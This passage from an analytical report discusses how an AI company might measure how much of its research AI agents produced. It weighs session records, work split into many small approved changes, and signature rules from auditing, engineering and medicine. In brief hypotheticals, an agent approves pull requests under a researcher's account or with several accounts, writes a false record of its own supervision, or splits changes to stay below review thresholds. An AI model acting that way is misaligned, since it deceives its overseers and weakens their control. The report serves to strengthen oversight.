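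The correction also fails if the error rates change. If a new model wrote in a less recognisable style and the classifier caught only 70% of its functions, the formula would give about 21% even though the true share was still 29%. Daniotti and colleagues built their original training set with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so anyone applying that classifier to code from late 2026 would need to retrain it and measure its errors again.

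Detectors can misclassify code for trivial reasons. *Droid* (2025), a collection of data and models for detecting AI code, includes a human-written program that a detector labelled as AI, apparently because of spacing and stock phrases in its comments. In another example, the detector labelled AI code as human mainly because it contained a standard licence notice. Mixed work is even harder to classify. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test for such detectors, includes human and AI categories, plus one for hybrid code and one for code from models trained to imitate people and fool detectors. Much of the research code at an AI company is probably hybrid, and a "hybrid" label does not show who did most of the work.

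### Working from the session record

A company that keeps its agents' session records does not need to infer who produced a piece of work. A session record is the saved log of what a person asked an agent to do, what the agent did and what it wrote. The classification should start with these records and treat the name on the commit as a clue to where the relevant one might be.

1. Find every session that touched the relevant files before the merge, including sessions of agents that other agents started. For Codex, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists the settings for where it writes its logs and stores the state of agent jobs.
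2. Recover the original commits from the pull request if the team squash-merged it.
3. Compare the merged text with what the agent wrote. Ignore differences in spacing, since an automatic formatter may have changed them, and check for renamed variables.
4. Read what the person typed. If she pasted in her own function and the agent returned it with a small fix, the text will match the agent's output even though she wrote it.
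5. Record the producer as the agent, the person or both, and note separately who supplied the idea and who approved the result.

For the training-order experiment described at the start, the merged change might have 400 lines, all under the researcher's name. The session record shows that the agent wrote 360 of them, which were merged unchanged, and another 25 that she then edited. The remaining 15 appear in no session. These counts suggest that the agent produced the code, but the right label also depends on what the 15 lines do. If they replace a faulty comparison between the two models with a sound one, she produced an important part of the experiment, and "both" is the fairer label. If they only change the colours of a chart, the agent is still the producer.

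The same method works for research that leaves little code behind. An investigator can match an experiment's settings to the session in which someone chose them, or a paragraph of the results to the agent's draft.

### When no session record survives

Without a session record, the best substitutes are other records from the time, such as the model provider's usage logs, the company's bills for agent use and the logs of who or what launched each experiment. These can show that an agent was running on the project, but usually not which lines it wrote. A pull request from an agent's own account is fairly strong evidence that the agent produced at least the first version. A co-author line or a "codex/" branch is evidence of AI use, but a "claude/" branch alone is only weak evidence of it, and the absence of such markers is almost no evidence of human work.

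The amount of work committed in a day can also show that AI was involved. In its study of the Codex repository, Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each pull request without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 41 core contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. If the estimates are close, AI almost certainly did a large part of the work on those days, because nobody could have done that much unaided. But the estimates are too rough for the method to work well outside such extreme cases. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest.

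The investigator should also ask the person who made the commit, preferably within days and with the code open. Their answer is better than a guess from the name on the commit, but Daniotti and colleagues point to research suggesting that people under-report their use of AI at work to avoid being judged. The investigator should record the answer as the person's own account and say what other evidence supports it.

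If the evidence still does not show who produced the work, the right label is "producer unknown". Counting such work as human because a human name is on it would repeat the problem the investigation was meant to solve. Suppose the records show that agents produced 500 of a company's 1,000 changes and people produced 300, with no usable evidence for the other 200. The agents' share is then between 50% and 70%, and the company should publish that range along with the number of unknowns. It can narrow the range in future by storing session records centrally and keeping them for as long as it keeps the code.

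## Counting work that was split into separately approved pieces

Even a company that knows who produced every change has to decide what to count. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find a better way to filter training data. The agent plans the project, works on it for 40 hours and submits 40 changes. A colleague approves each one in three minutes. In the same month, people on the team finish nine small projects without AI, each with a single change.

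A change-by-change review of the agent's project would show a human decision on every change, even though a human gave one instruction and spent two hours on approvals for 40 hours of work. The agent also made the most important decisions without submitting them for approval: which filters to try, how to compare them and when to stop.

AI did 10% of the work when counted by project (1 of 10) and 82% when counted by change (40 of 49). If the company counts every approved change as human work, AI's share is 0%.

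Splitting can move AI's share either way. If the agent had submitted everything as one large change, the count by change would also have been 10%, so splitting raised AI's share to 82%. But splitting also makes the work look closely supervised rather than autonomous, because a person approved it 40 times along the way instead of once after 40 hours. Under a rule that counts closely supervised work as human, splitting would lower the share from 10% to zero. People can also shift the share by splitting their own work. If they had cut each of their nine projects into ten changes, AI's share by change would have been 40 of 130, or 31%, even though the work was the same.

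In practice, a count by change can depend heavily on a few prolific accounts. In the public repositories that Bodkin and colleagues studied, 40 accounts submitted about 15% of the pull requests merged in the second quarter of 2026. The researchers call these accounts "fleet operators", defined as accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter of the study. Their share had been under 5% in early 2024. The definition uses only volume, so it does not show how much of this work came from AI, but a count by change gives these accounts a lot of weight however little each change did.

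### Lines, hours and estimated effort

A company could instead weight work by its size. Suppose the agent's 40 changes contain 7,000 lines of code and the nine human changes contain 3,000. People spent 54 hours on their projects and two hours approving the agent's changes. A skilled person without AI would have needed about 66 hours for the agent's project.

| Unit | AI | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
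| Projects | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Changes | 40 | 49 | 82% |
| Lines | 7,000 | 10,000 | 70% |
| Hours that agents and people worked | 40 | 96 | 42% |
| Hours a person would have needed | 66 | 120 | 55% |

Splitting has little effect on the last three rows, because 40 small changes add up to the same number of lines and hours as one large one. But each of these units has its own problems.

Lines are easy to count but measure research poorly. A one-line change to how fast a model learns can matter more than 5,000 lines of script-generated settings. In the second quarter of 2026, Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 16.4% of merged pull requests, but those pull requests contained 20.6% of the merged lines. They counted added and deleted lines, including those in generated files, and capped each pull request at 20,000 lines. The cap sensibly keeps one enormous file from dominating the total,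 but it makes the total depend again on how people split their work. A 100,000-line change counts as 20,000 lines if someone submits it as one pull request, but as 100,000 if they split it into five equal ones.

Hours worked have the same weakness as OpenAI's agent-workdays, since a faster model lowers the figure. If next year's model finished the same project in 20 hours, AI's share in the example would fall from 42% to 26%.

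Estimated human hours are probably the best of these weights, because they measure agents' and people's work in the same way. The estimates are rough, as Epoch AI's were for the Codex repository. If estimates for the filtering project ranged from 40 to 100 hours, AI's share would range from 43% to 65%, which is still much narrower than 10% to 82%. Estimating the whole project at once is better, because someone who estimated each change separately might allow 15 minutes every time for learning the surrounding code, which would add ten hours and raise AI's share from 55% to 58%. This weight can also exaggerate AI's part in the research by crediting agents with work that no person would have bothered to do, such as testing 200 filters that were very unlikely to help.

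The choice of weights can determine whether two groups appear to differ. With fleet accounts excluded, people reviewed 71% of the merged pull requests with traces of AI in June 2026 and 79% of those without. That comparison gives every pull request the same weight, so the busiest repositories dominate it. When Bodkin and colleagues instead averaged across repositories, weighting each by its number of core contributors, both rates were about 78%. Neither calculation is wrong, but only the first suggests that AI work gets less review.

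### What makes a single contribution

Bodkin and colleagues used pull requests because the data were accessible, but they acknowledge that most contributions consist of several pull requests. They define a contribution by its purpose and effect, regardless of size. It is a meaningful unit of research and development that a person or team is accountable for and that changes the organisation's products or beliefs. A completed experiment and its conclusion would qualify, as would a new training recipe, an added dataset or a faster version of a system.

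This works well for the 40 changes, which form one contribution because they serve one purpose, filtering the data better, and have one main effect. The reference to beliefs is also valuable because a count of contributions would include the project even if the agent had found that no filter helped and merged nothing. A count of merged changes would miss it.

The definition is less helpful about where a contribution begins and ends. Bodkin and colleagues wrote it for audits in which independent auditors choose a contribution to examine. An auditor needs only one sensible boundary at a time, but a company that publishes a percentage has to divide all its work without gaps or overlaps. It could split the filtering project into four contributions (the filter, the test suite, a speed improvement and the final comparison), which would make AI's share 4 of 13, or 31%. It could instead exclude three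 of the nine human projects as too trivial to be "meaningful", which would make the share 1 of 7, or 14%. Both decisions are defensible, so a company that makes them after seeing the results can choose the figure it prefers. It should therefore fix the boundaries when the work starts, or have someone with no stake in the figure draw them.

Epoch AI faced a similar choice when listing research tasks. It divided a task whenever AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times, and noted that other levels of detail were possible. This helps keep a rating from averaging over very different kinds of work, but it would not suit finished projects. If a company split a project wherever work passed between an agent and a person, every piece would have a single producer, and the figure would again depend on the number of pieces.

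Shared infrastructure is harder to classify. Suppose six of the agent's changes rebuild the team's data loader, the program that feeds examples to a model during training, and three of the human projects then use it. The loader could count as part of the filtering project, because the agent rebuilt it to test filters, or as a separate contribution, because other projects use it. The definition does not settle whether purpose or effect matters more. Either way, the company should count the loader only once. Otherwise, it would credit AI with a part in three projects that people carried out themselves, all because of the same six changes.

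The definition is even harder to apply when agents run continuously. Some open-source projects, such as Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, already have agents run research in a loop with no person reviewing the intermediate work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a stage of AI adoption in which Claude starts most agents and people step in only for exceptions. According to Bodkin and colleagues, he wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic was one step short of this stage and pushing towards it. At that stage, there may be no human request to mark the start of a project. If someone told an agent in June to keep making training faster, everything it did by December might count as one contribution.

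The best way to divide such a run is probably by each result that changes what the company uses or believes, such as a faster method that it adopts. Dividing it by approval would bring back the original problem. When the results are hard to separate, the company can report the run on its own line, with the estimated human hours for each month.

### Two legal rules against splitting

US law has dealt with comparable problems in banking and in environmental review. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so customers who want to avoid a report have a reason to split their money into smaller transactions. Under *Aggregation*, a section of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in or out in one business day. All its domestic branches count as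 one bank. Two cash deposits of $6,000 at different branches on the same day therefore require a report if the bank knows both are for one customer, whatever the customer's reason for splitting the money.

Splitting transactions to evade the report is a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, which Congress enacted in 1986, sets a penalty of up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The transactions can be spread over several days and banks, but the person must have intended to evade the report. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a body of US bank regulators, gives the example in its *Appendix G* of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should look into the deposits and the customer's history but should not assume that the customer structured them.

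Under an aggregation rule for AI research, a company would add up every change that came from the same request, including changes in other repositories and changes by agents that the first agent started, and then classify the total. The agent's 40 changes would count as one project with one instruction and two hours of approvals, and nobody would have to prove why the agent had split them. Grouping changes by request would work better than the one-day limit, which an agent could avoid by submitting one change a day for 40 days. The condition that a bank must know about the connection would also be risky to copy, because a company could escape the rule by not recording which request led to which change.

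A rule against structuring would apply only to someone who split work to change a figure or avoid a closer review. An instruction to an agent to keep every change just below the size that triggers a second reviewer would be strong evidence of that intent. FFIEC notes that bank staff may spot structured money orders by their consecutive numbers and matching handwriting, and an investigator could likewise look for consecutive pull requests with nearly identical descriptions. Those would be much weaker evidence, because agents often write similar descriptions and splitting a large change is normal practice, so they would only justify checking the session record.

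The environmental rule determines which pieces belong together. US agencies must assess the effects of major projects before approving them, and an agency could make a large road look harmless by assessing it a few miles at a time, which lawyers call segmentation. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (2026) require that the project under assessment connect "logical termini", meaning sensible end points, and be long enough for a broad look at its effects. It must also have "independent utility", meaning it would be usable and worth its cost even if nobody built anything else in the area, and it must not restrict the choice of alternatives for other foreseeable projects. The government-wide regulations on environmental review ended in 2025, but the department kept these tests in its own rules. According to the Federal Highway Administration,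 the tests are meant to allow a meaningful comparison of alternatives and to prevent commitments to a project before it is fully evaluated.

All three tests translate fairly well to research:

- **Logical termini.** A piece of research should run from a question to an answer. Code that sets up a comparison is not a complete unit without the result.
- **Independent utility.** A change can stand alone if the team would want it even if the rest of the project never arrived. A bug fix usually passes, while half of a new filtering method does not.
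- **Alternatives.** The first few approvals should not commit the team to a design that nobody has examined. By the thirtieth change, rejecting the agent's basic approach would mean undoing the previous 29, so a reviewer's freedom to say no is much smaller than it looks.

The test of independent utility also gives a reasonable result for the data loader. If the team would have wanted the new loader without the filter, it is a separate contribution, and AI's share becomes 2 of 11, or 18%. If the loader was useful only for testing filters when the agent built it, it belongs to the filtering project.

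The tests still leave a lot of discretion to whoever applies them. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, identifies four federal appeals decisions that year on claims that an agency had segmented a project, and the agencies won all four. In one case, the court accepted that replacing compressors on a gas pipeline was separate from the project under review, and called this a reasonable "manageable line" for the agency to draw. In two others, the agency had no authority over the facility its critics wanted included. An AI company could not use that defence for its own research, since it has authority over all its teams. But no court would check where the company drew its lines, so it should publish its test and a few borderline cases with the percentage.

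### The case for small changes

An engineer might object that all this penalises good practice. A change of 175 lines is much easier for reviewers to understand than one of 7,000, and easier for the team to undo if something goes wrong. An agent that submits its work in small pieces may be improving human oversight.

Research on code review supports the general idea. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird in which reviewers reported that understanding the change was their main difficulty. They also cite a 2014 study of three software projects by McIntosh and colleagues, which found that participation in review predicted software quality, measured by post-release defects. Neither finding is about the size of changes. But if understanding is the main difficulty, smaller changes very plausibly help, and if participation matters, a team has good reason to make reviewing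 easier.

Splitting the work helps only if reviewers use the opportunity to examine each piece. At three minutes per change, the colleague in the example gets through the agent's code at about one line per second, and splitting it into 40 pieces has not given him any more time to read it.

A reviewer who sees one piece at a time can also miss faults that arise only when the pieces are combined. Suppose the agent's seventh change adds a new source of training text, and its thirty-first adds test questions taken from the same source. Each change looks fine on its own, but together they let the model train on material that includes the answers, so the new filter appears to work better than it does. A careful reviewer could approve both changes on different days without noticing the problem, while someone who read the plan and the final comparison together would have a good chance of finding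 it.

A team can keep its small changes and add one review of the finished project. It can also count by project without changing how it submits code, if every change carries an identifier for the request that led to it. The agent should add the identifier automatically and pass it to any agents it starts. Anyone with access to the records could then calculate the share by project and by change, and see how much of the difference comes from splitting.

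## What a signature requires in auditing, engineering and medicine

A review of a finished project ends with a signature. Auditors, engineers and doctors have long signed for other people's work, and their regulators have had to decide what a signer must do before signing. Data-protection and copyright law also have tests of human involvement, but signing in these professions is closer to what a researcher does when approving an AI agent's experiment.

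In auditing, engineering and medicine, some signature rules ensure that a competent person checked the work, and others determine whether the work may count as the signer's own. A company that reports how much of its research is human needs to know which of these two claims its approvals can support.

### Supervising an audit

Companies that sell shares to the US public must have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts. A senior member of the firm, the engagement partner, leads the audit, while less experienced staff do much of the detailed work, such as matching recorded sales to invoices. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates these firms. Its supervision standard, *AS 1201*, makes the partner responsible for the whole audit, including the work of people outside the firm.

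Before the work starts, the audit partner tells staff what their procedures are for, what to do and when, and what they should know about the company. During the audit, staff bring significant problems to the partner. Before the firm releases its report, the partner or another senior member of the team reviews whether staff did and documented the work, whether the work achieved its purpose, and whether the results support the conclusions.

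Other people can help with this review without reducing the partner's responsibility. The partner must also personally read enough of the file to determine that the team followed its plan, that its significant judgments were appropriate, and that the evidence supports the audit report. This is a sensible use of limited attention, and nearly the opposite of what the colleague did in approving the agent's 40 changes one by one. In the data-filtering project described earlier, the person in charge would not need to read all 7,000 lines of the agent's code, but would need to examine the choice of filters and the final comparison.

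How closely the partner must supervise depends on the size and complexity of the company, the task, the risk of a serious error in the accounts, and the knowledge and skill of the person doing the work. Knowledge and skill are hard to judge in an AI agent. A junior auditor who handles a difficult valuation well can probably handle an easy one, but an agent may write an excellent data loader and then fail to notice that the test questions are in the training data.

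The standard also covers cases where the lead auditor uses a second firm to supervise a third. The lead auditor must evaluate that supervision, and can take the second firm's review into account when deciding how much to review directly. Similarly, a company whose agents review each other's code could reasonably review less itself if it regularly tested whether the reviewing agent catches faults. But the people accountable for the second firm's review can lose their right to practise, and a reviewing agent faces no comparable penalty.

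### The audit file and the second reviewer

Auditing firms must record much that Git leaves out. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires the file to show clearly that the work was in fact performed, who performed it, who reviewed it and when. Under the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, the file must contain enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to determine all this.

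Several of its other requirements would be just as useful in research:

- The file must identify what the auditors inspected, for example by listing the numbers of the cheques in a sample.
- It must include significant information that contradicts the auditor's final conclusions. A research team would have to keep the runs in which the new filter did worse.
- The firm must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing its report. The limit used to be 45 days, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024).
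- Nobody may delete anything after the file is complete. People may add to it, but each addition needs a date, a name and a reason.
- The firm must normally keep the file for seven years.

If the file does not show that the auditors did the work, an oral explanation alone is not enough. They can use one only to clarify written evidence. A reviewer who approved an agent's experiment in June and is asked in December what he checked will probably answer honestly, but he may well be remembering what he usually checks.

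A second senior auditor, the engagement quality reviewer, must approve the audit before the firm releases its report. The PCAOB's *AS 1220* requires this reviewer to be independent of the audited company and competent enough to have led the audit. To stay objective, the reviewer may not make decisions for the audit team, and normally cannot have led either of the previous two audits. The reviewer evaluates the team's significant judgments by talking to its members and reading their documents. The reviewer may approve the audit only if he or she has done this with due care and knows of no significant deficiency.

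The firm must record who carried out the quality review, which documents they reviewed, and the date of approval or the reasons for refusing it. The list of documents is the most useful of these for judging how thorough a review was. An approved pull request has a name and a date, but it usually has no list of what the reviewer opened, such as the training data or the script that compared the two models.

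### The sign-offs at BF Borgers

Proper paperwork does not guarantee that anyone did the work. On 3 May 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, over audits and reviews that went into more than 1,500 public filings between January 2021 and June 2023. According to the SEC (2024), staff copied the working papers of earlier audits at Borgers' direction, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers falsely stated that planning meetings had taken place and that Borgers and a quality reviewer had reviewed and approved the work.

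Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* explains how BF Borgers produced the approvals. The firm's software let each person sign off on a working paper electronically. Borgers gave one staff member several usernames, and that person signed as the staff auditor, the partner and the quality reviewer within seconds. Winston & Strawn, another law firm, gave the same account of the SEC's findings. No quality reviewer had approved the work behind at least 1,625 filings and disclosures.

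The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Both accepted permanent suspensions from practising before the SEC as accountants.

The file contained the names and dates that the documentation standard asks for, so a reader who checked only for those entries would have found little wrong. Other details showed that the record was false. The sign-offs came seconds apart, and the text matched the previous audit except for the dates. The workload was also implausible. PCAOB inspectors had noted that one partner was responsible for 147 audits in a year, while two quality reviewers had 103 and 74. If the partner worked 2,000 hours and did nothing else, he had less than 14 hours for each audit, which is very little time to plan, supervise and personally review the main judgments.

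This took a long time to have consequences. The firm's 2019 inspection report found deficiencies in eight of nine audits, and its 2022 report found them in all 11. Meanwhile, the firm grew from 80 public-company clients in 2019 to 168 at the start of the 2021 inspection. Inspection is therefore only a partial safeguard, even when inspectors can demand the files and are looking at the right problem.

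An AI company could end up with similar records without any fraud. An agent working under a researcher's account may be able to approve a pull request as her, and an agent with access to three accounts could act as author, reviewer and approver. The company can make this much harder by requiring the reviewer to approve changes with something the agent cannot operate, such as a security key that has to be physically touched. The key would show that a person approved the change, but not that they had read it, just as people signed papers they had not read in the mass signing of US foreclosure papers.

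### The plan to publish partners' hours

Investors cannot see an audit file, so they know little about how closely senior people supervised the work. In April 2024, the PCAOB proposed to give them a rough measure. The PCAOB's *Docket 041* dates the proposal to 9 April, a few weeks before the Borgers charges. The PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024), the final version, defined the measure as follows:

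Partner and manager involvement = hours worked by partners and managers on the audit team ÷ total audit hours

If partners and managers worked 900 of an audit's 6,000 hours, their share would be 15%. Firms would have reported this share for each audit of a larger public company and for all such audits combined. It left out the quality reviewer's hours, partly because they were too few to affect the result.

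The PCAOB argued that a low share could mean senior people were spending too little time supervising junior staff, and it cited research linking greater senior involvement to signs of better audits. Critics replied that counting hours would draw attention to time rather than effectiveness. Others pointed out that the right amount of supervision varies with the company and the team, so investors could misread the figure for a single audit. The PCAOB accepted part of this, noting that an unusually high share might mean the audit was complex or had run into trouble. It called its measures proxies because nobody can measure care and scepticism directly.

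The critics were right that the figure could not show whether a particular review was good. It would still have helped identify extreme cases, because an audit with almost no senior hours is unlikely to have had much senior review.

The PCAOB adopted the rule on 21 November 2024 and planned for it to take effect in October 2027 if the SEC approved. The PCAOB withdrew the rule on 11 February 2025, before the SEC had decided, as the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (2025) confirms. The main US accountants' association called the decision to withdraw "the right one", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules requiring extensive firm and engagement metrics*. A revival looks unlikely for now, because Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported in May that the PCAOB's new leaders had dropped nearly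 all of their predecessors' pending rules.

Audit firms must disclose some facts about who did the work, including the engagement partner's name and the other firms that took part. In December 2025, the PCAOB sanctioned a firm for repeatedly failing to disclose who had worked on its audits. No equivalent duty applies to published figures on AI's share of research.

An AI company could voluntarily publish a version of the withdrawn measure by dividing the hours people spent directing and reviewing a project by the total hours people and agents worked on it. But a faster agent would work fewer hours, which would make human involvement look greater, so it would be safer to publish only the human hours for each large project. An outsider would learn more from knowing that approvals took two hours for the whole data-filtering project than from knowing that a person approved all 40 changes.

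### Responsible charge in engineering

In the United States, a licensed engineer puts a personal seal on final plans for work such as bridges and buildings. The seal means that the engineer was in "responsible charge" of the work, though junior engineers and drafters often draw the plans. Each state writes its own rules, and the national council of state licensing boards, NCEES, publishes templates for them in its *Model Rules* (2022) and a companion model law. The model law defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision.

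Under the Alabama Administrative Code, an engineer who signs plans must have made the decisions on technical policy and design and exercised professional judgment in everything the plans contain. A client should reasonably be able to presume that the engineer they hired is providing the service. Nebraska's rule (*110 Neb. Admin. Code, ch. 6, § 4*) requires the engineer to examine and direct the work throughout its development and to be able to answer questions about its engineering decisions in reasonable detail.

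Engineers call it plan stamping when someone seals plans that they neither prepared nor supervised. North Carolina's *21 N.C. Admin. Code 56.1101* makes it misconduct to seal another person's work without having been in responsible charge of it, even if the work contains no mistakes. An engineer who seals a bridge's plans the same morning they first see them has misrepresented how the plans were prepared, even if the bridge is safe.

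Control is harder to define. *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (2024), from North Carolina's licensing board, NCBELS, explains that engineers in the state could previously be in responsible charge only of their own employees' work. The old rule also listed duties such as handling client contacts, financial control and staff training. The state widened the rule on 1 May 2024, according to NC Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*. Ethics training material published in 2026 by NCDOT, the state's transportation department, summarises the current duty as direct control of the work and full professional knowledge of it. That version is easier to apply to AI agents because they are not employees.

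Some states allow a thorough review to replace supervision, but only in limited cases. Utah's law, as reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, lets an engineer seal plans prepared by another licensed engineer or an architect after thoroughly reviewing all of the work and making any necessary corrections. If a subordinate or drafter prepared the plans, a licensed engineer must have supervised the work. The difference makes sense because a licensed engineer or architect was already bound by professional standards while preparing the plans.

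An AI agent has no licence, so an engineer could not use the review route for plans that an agent produced. The engineer could instead claim to have personally prepared the plans, using the agent as a drawing tool. This is plausible if the engineer chose the layout, loads and materials and the agent drew them. If the agent made those choices, the claim has the same flaw as calling an agent's experiment human work because a person typed the request.

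### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The best-known American case about an engineer's seal followed the collapse of two suspended walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City on 17 July 1981, which killed 114 people. In the engineers' drawings, both walkways hung from the same long steel rods. The company making the steelwork proposed two sets of shorter rods instead, so that the lower walkway would hang from the upper one. This was easier to build, but it roughly doubled the load on the connections supporting the upper walkway.

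The engineering firm reviewed the steel company's drawings of the new arrangement and returned them with its review stamp. Nobody at the firm had calculated whether the connections could carry the load. Federal investigators later found that even the original connections would have fallen well short of the city's building code.

Missouri revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer who worked under him. The engineers argued that, by custom, the steel company designed such connections. The state's court of appeals upheld the discipline in 1988, holding that an engineer who seals structural drawings is responsible for the safety of the design and cannot use custom or commercial pressure to shift that responsibility to someone else.

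Under the decision, the seal firmly establishes who must answer for the work, but it is not evidence that anyone reviewed it. The decision held Gillum responsible for connections that no one at his firm had properly checked.

The fault also arose from a change that looked minor on its own, as with the agent's seventh and thirty-first changes in the filtering project. A reviewer could see that two rods had replaced one and still miss the effect on the load. If an agent departs from an approved plan, someone needs to examine the effect on the whole experiment, even when the change is only one line.

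### Drawings drafted by AI

Engineers have begun to ask how these rules apply to AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2024) followed numerous inquiries from licensed engineers. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has considered a case in which an engineer used AI to draft a report and AI-assisted tools to produce design documents. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but reviewed the design only "at a high level".

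The board considered the engineer's review of the design too slight for the engineer to have been in responsible charge. It did not object to the drafting tools, and it supports new technology in engineering as long as engineers use it professionally. The same engineer, using AI on the same project, therefore met the standard of review for one document but not for the other. A company that classifies a whole project by its best-reviewed part would miss this difference in review.

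The board also concluded that the engineer had no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. This is defensible for a sealed drawing, because the seal has never identified who drafted it and the engineer is responsible for it either way. It would be a poor rule for a company that publishes AI's share of its research, since readers of that figure want to know how much of the work AI did.

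### Countersignatures in teaching hospitals

At American teaching hospitals, senior physicians supervise residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, helps hospitals pay for residents and pays senior physicians a separate fee for treating patients. If a resident treated a patient and the senior physician only countersigned the notes, Medicare could pay for the same work twice.

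In the 1990s, the health department's inspector general began looking for such bills. The University of Pennsylvania's physicians agreed in 1995 to pay about $30 million to settle the government's claims. The inspector general then extended the audits to teaching hospitals across the country. Auditors compared bills with patients' records for evidence that the senior physician had been personally involved, and they did not accept a countersignature on a resident's note as sufficient.

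The hospitals reasonably objected that Medicare's regional payment contractors had given inconsistent guidance on whether the senior physician had to be present, so some hospitals could have believed that their bills were correct. In 1997, the department limited the audits to places where the contractors had issued clear guidance beforehand. The objection mattered for deciding who deserved a penalty, though it didn't make a countersignature good evidence of treatment. An AI company should likewise define human involvement before it collects the figures, because it cannot fairly accuse a researcher of false reporting under a definition that nobody had written down.

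Medicare's present rule, which took effect in July 1996, requires the senior physician to be present for the key part of the service. In surgery, the physician must be present for all critical parts and immediately available throughout. The rule has exceptions, including one for some routine primary care. The patient's record must show that the physician was present. For years, Medicare's guidance gave "Agree with above", followed by a countersignature, as an example of an inadequate note.

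The physician no longer has to write the note saying they were present, because a resident or nurse can do it. This saves some needless typing, and it is reasonable when the note's author was in the room and would risk their own career by lying. A company should be more careful about letting an agent write the record of how the agent was supervised. An agent could produce "the researcher reviewed the design" from a standard template whether or not she had, so the session record is better evidence.

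The presence rule also requires someone to decide which part of the work is key. For the training-order experiment, this is probably the choice of how to compare the two models, and perhaps the interpretation of the results. A researcher who worked through those with the agent would have been meaningfully present, even if she didn't watch the training runs. Watching every run would not be enough if she left the comparison to the agent.

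### Applying the rules to AI research

The three professions' rules would treat the colleague's ninety-second approval of the training-order experiment differently from his afternoon of checking.

| Rule | Ninety-second approval | Afternoon of checking after the work |
|---|---|---|
| Quality review in auditing | Fails, because he evaluated none of the main judgments | Passes, if he took no part in the team's decisions and recorded what he examined |
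| Responsible charge in engineering | Fails | Fails, because he did not direct the work and the agent has no licence |
| Physician's presence in medicine | Fails | Fails, because he was absent when the agent designed the comparison |

The afternoon's review was substantive, but it fails two of the rules because they govern whether the signer may present the work as a service they provided. The company could fairly report the experiment as "human-reviewed", but to call it "human-led" it would need evidence beyond the review that a person directed the agent at the points that mattered.

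Much of the auditors' record-keeping would work for AI research with little change. For the afternoon's review, a record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Person responsible | The researcher, named before the agent started |
| Producer | The agent, for the code, training runs and summary |
| Human direction | The original request; no later instructions |
| Reviewer and date | The colleague, 12 May |
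| Material examined | Both data lists, the comparison script and a repeat run with a new random seed |
| Evidence against the conclusion | One early run in which the new order did slightly worse |

A reviewer could fill in this record within a few minutes, and software could supply most of it. The company should lock the record soon after merging the work and require a name, date and reason for any later addition. It should name one person as responsible for the whole contribution, since 40 approvers who are each responsible for one change may leave nobody responsible for the result.

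Penalties can partly carry over to AI research. A company can take away someone's right to approve work if they record a review they did not do. The penalty should apply even when the research is sound, as it does for plan stamping, because otherwise the reviewer faces no consequences for a false record until something goes wrong. But the company also benefits from quick approvals, and a manager who wants a model finished may not look hard for false ones. In the Hyatt case, a state board with no such interest revoked the engineers' licences.

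AI researchers have no comparable licence to lose. A licence also shows, before any particular job, that its holder has some basic competence. Without one, an AI company has to judge competence for each reviewer and each kind of work. Someone who understands data loading very well may be unable to tell whether an experiment on model deception was sound, and a job title such as "research engineer" does not show whether they can.

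Auditors and engineers can also check work against settled standards. Accounting rules determine when a company may record a sale, and building codes specify the load a walkway must carry. In much of AI research, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and experts may disagree about what would count as a good test. A company can require some fairly standard checks, such as looking for test questions in the training data or repeating a result with different random seeds, but a reviewer could complete them all and still miss that the experiment does not answer its question.

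The pace of the work is the hardest difference to deal with. The engineers on Lopopolo's team at OpenAI each handled about 3.5 pull requests a day, or roughly 800 in a working year. A pull request is much smaller than an audit, so that number can't fairly be compared with the 147 audits of Borgers' partner. But if every pull request took an afternoon to check, each engineer could review only about two a day and would have no time to request new work.

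A company could follow the auditors' practice of supervising riskier work more closely. For a new training method, a named person would be involved early and a second reviewer would check the work, while a batch of renamed functions might get only automated tests.

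## Setting how deep a review must go

A company that wants closer review for riskier work has to specify how deep each review must go. "Reviewed" is too vague, because it covers both a ninety-second approval and an afternoon of checking. A five-level scale of depth would separate most cases that matter.

### Five depths of review

| Depth | What the reviewer did | Record that would show it | Work that might need it |
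|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Approved only | Accepted the work, with no evidence of opening it | A name and a time | Renamed functions and other changes that tests cover and anyone can undo |
| 1. Read | Read the work and understood its purpose | The files the reviewer opened, and a sentence in their own words on what the change does | Routine code, internal tools, scripts that draw charts |
| 2. Tested or repeated | Ran a check that the work could have failed | The check, its settings and its output | A data loader, or an experiment that other people will build on |
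| 3. Materially questioned or changed | Raised a point that could have overturned the result, and settled it | The question, the evidence that answered it and any change that followed | A new training method, or a result that decides what the team does next |
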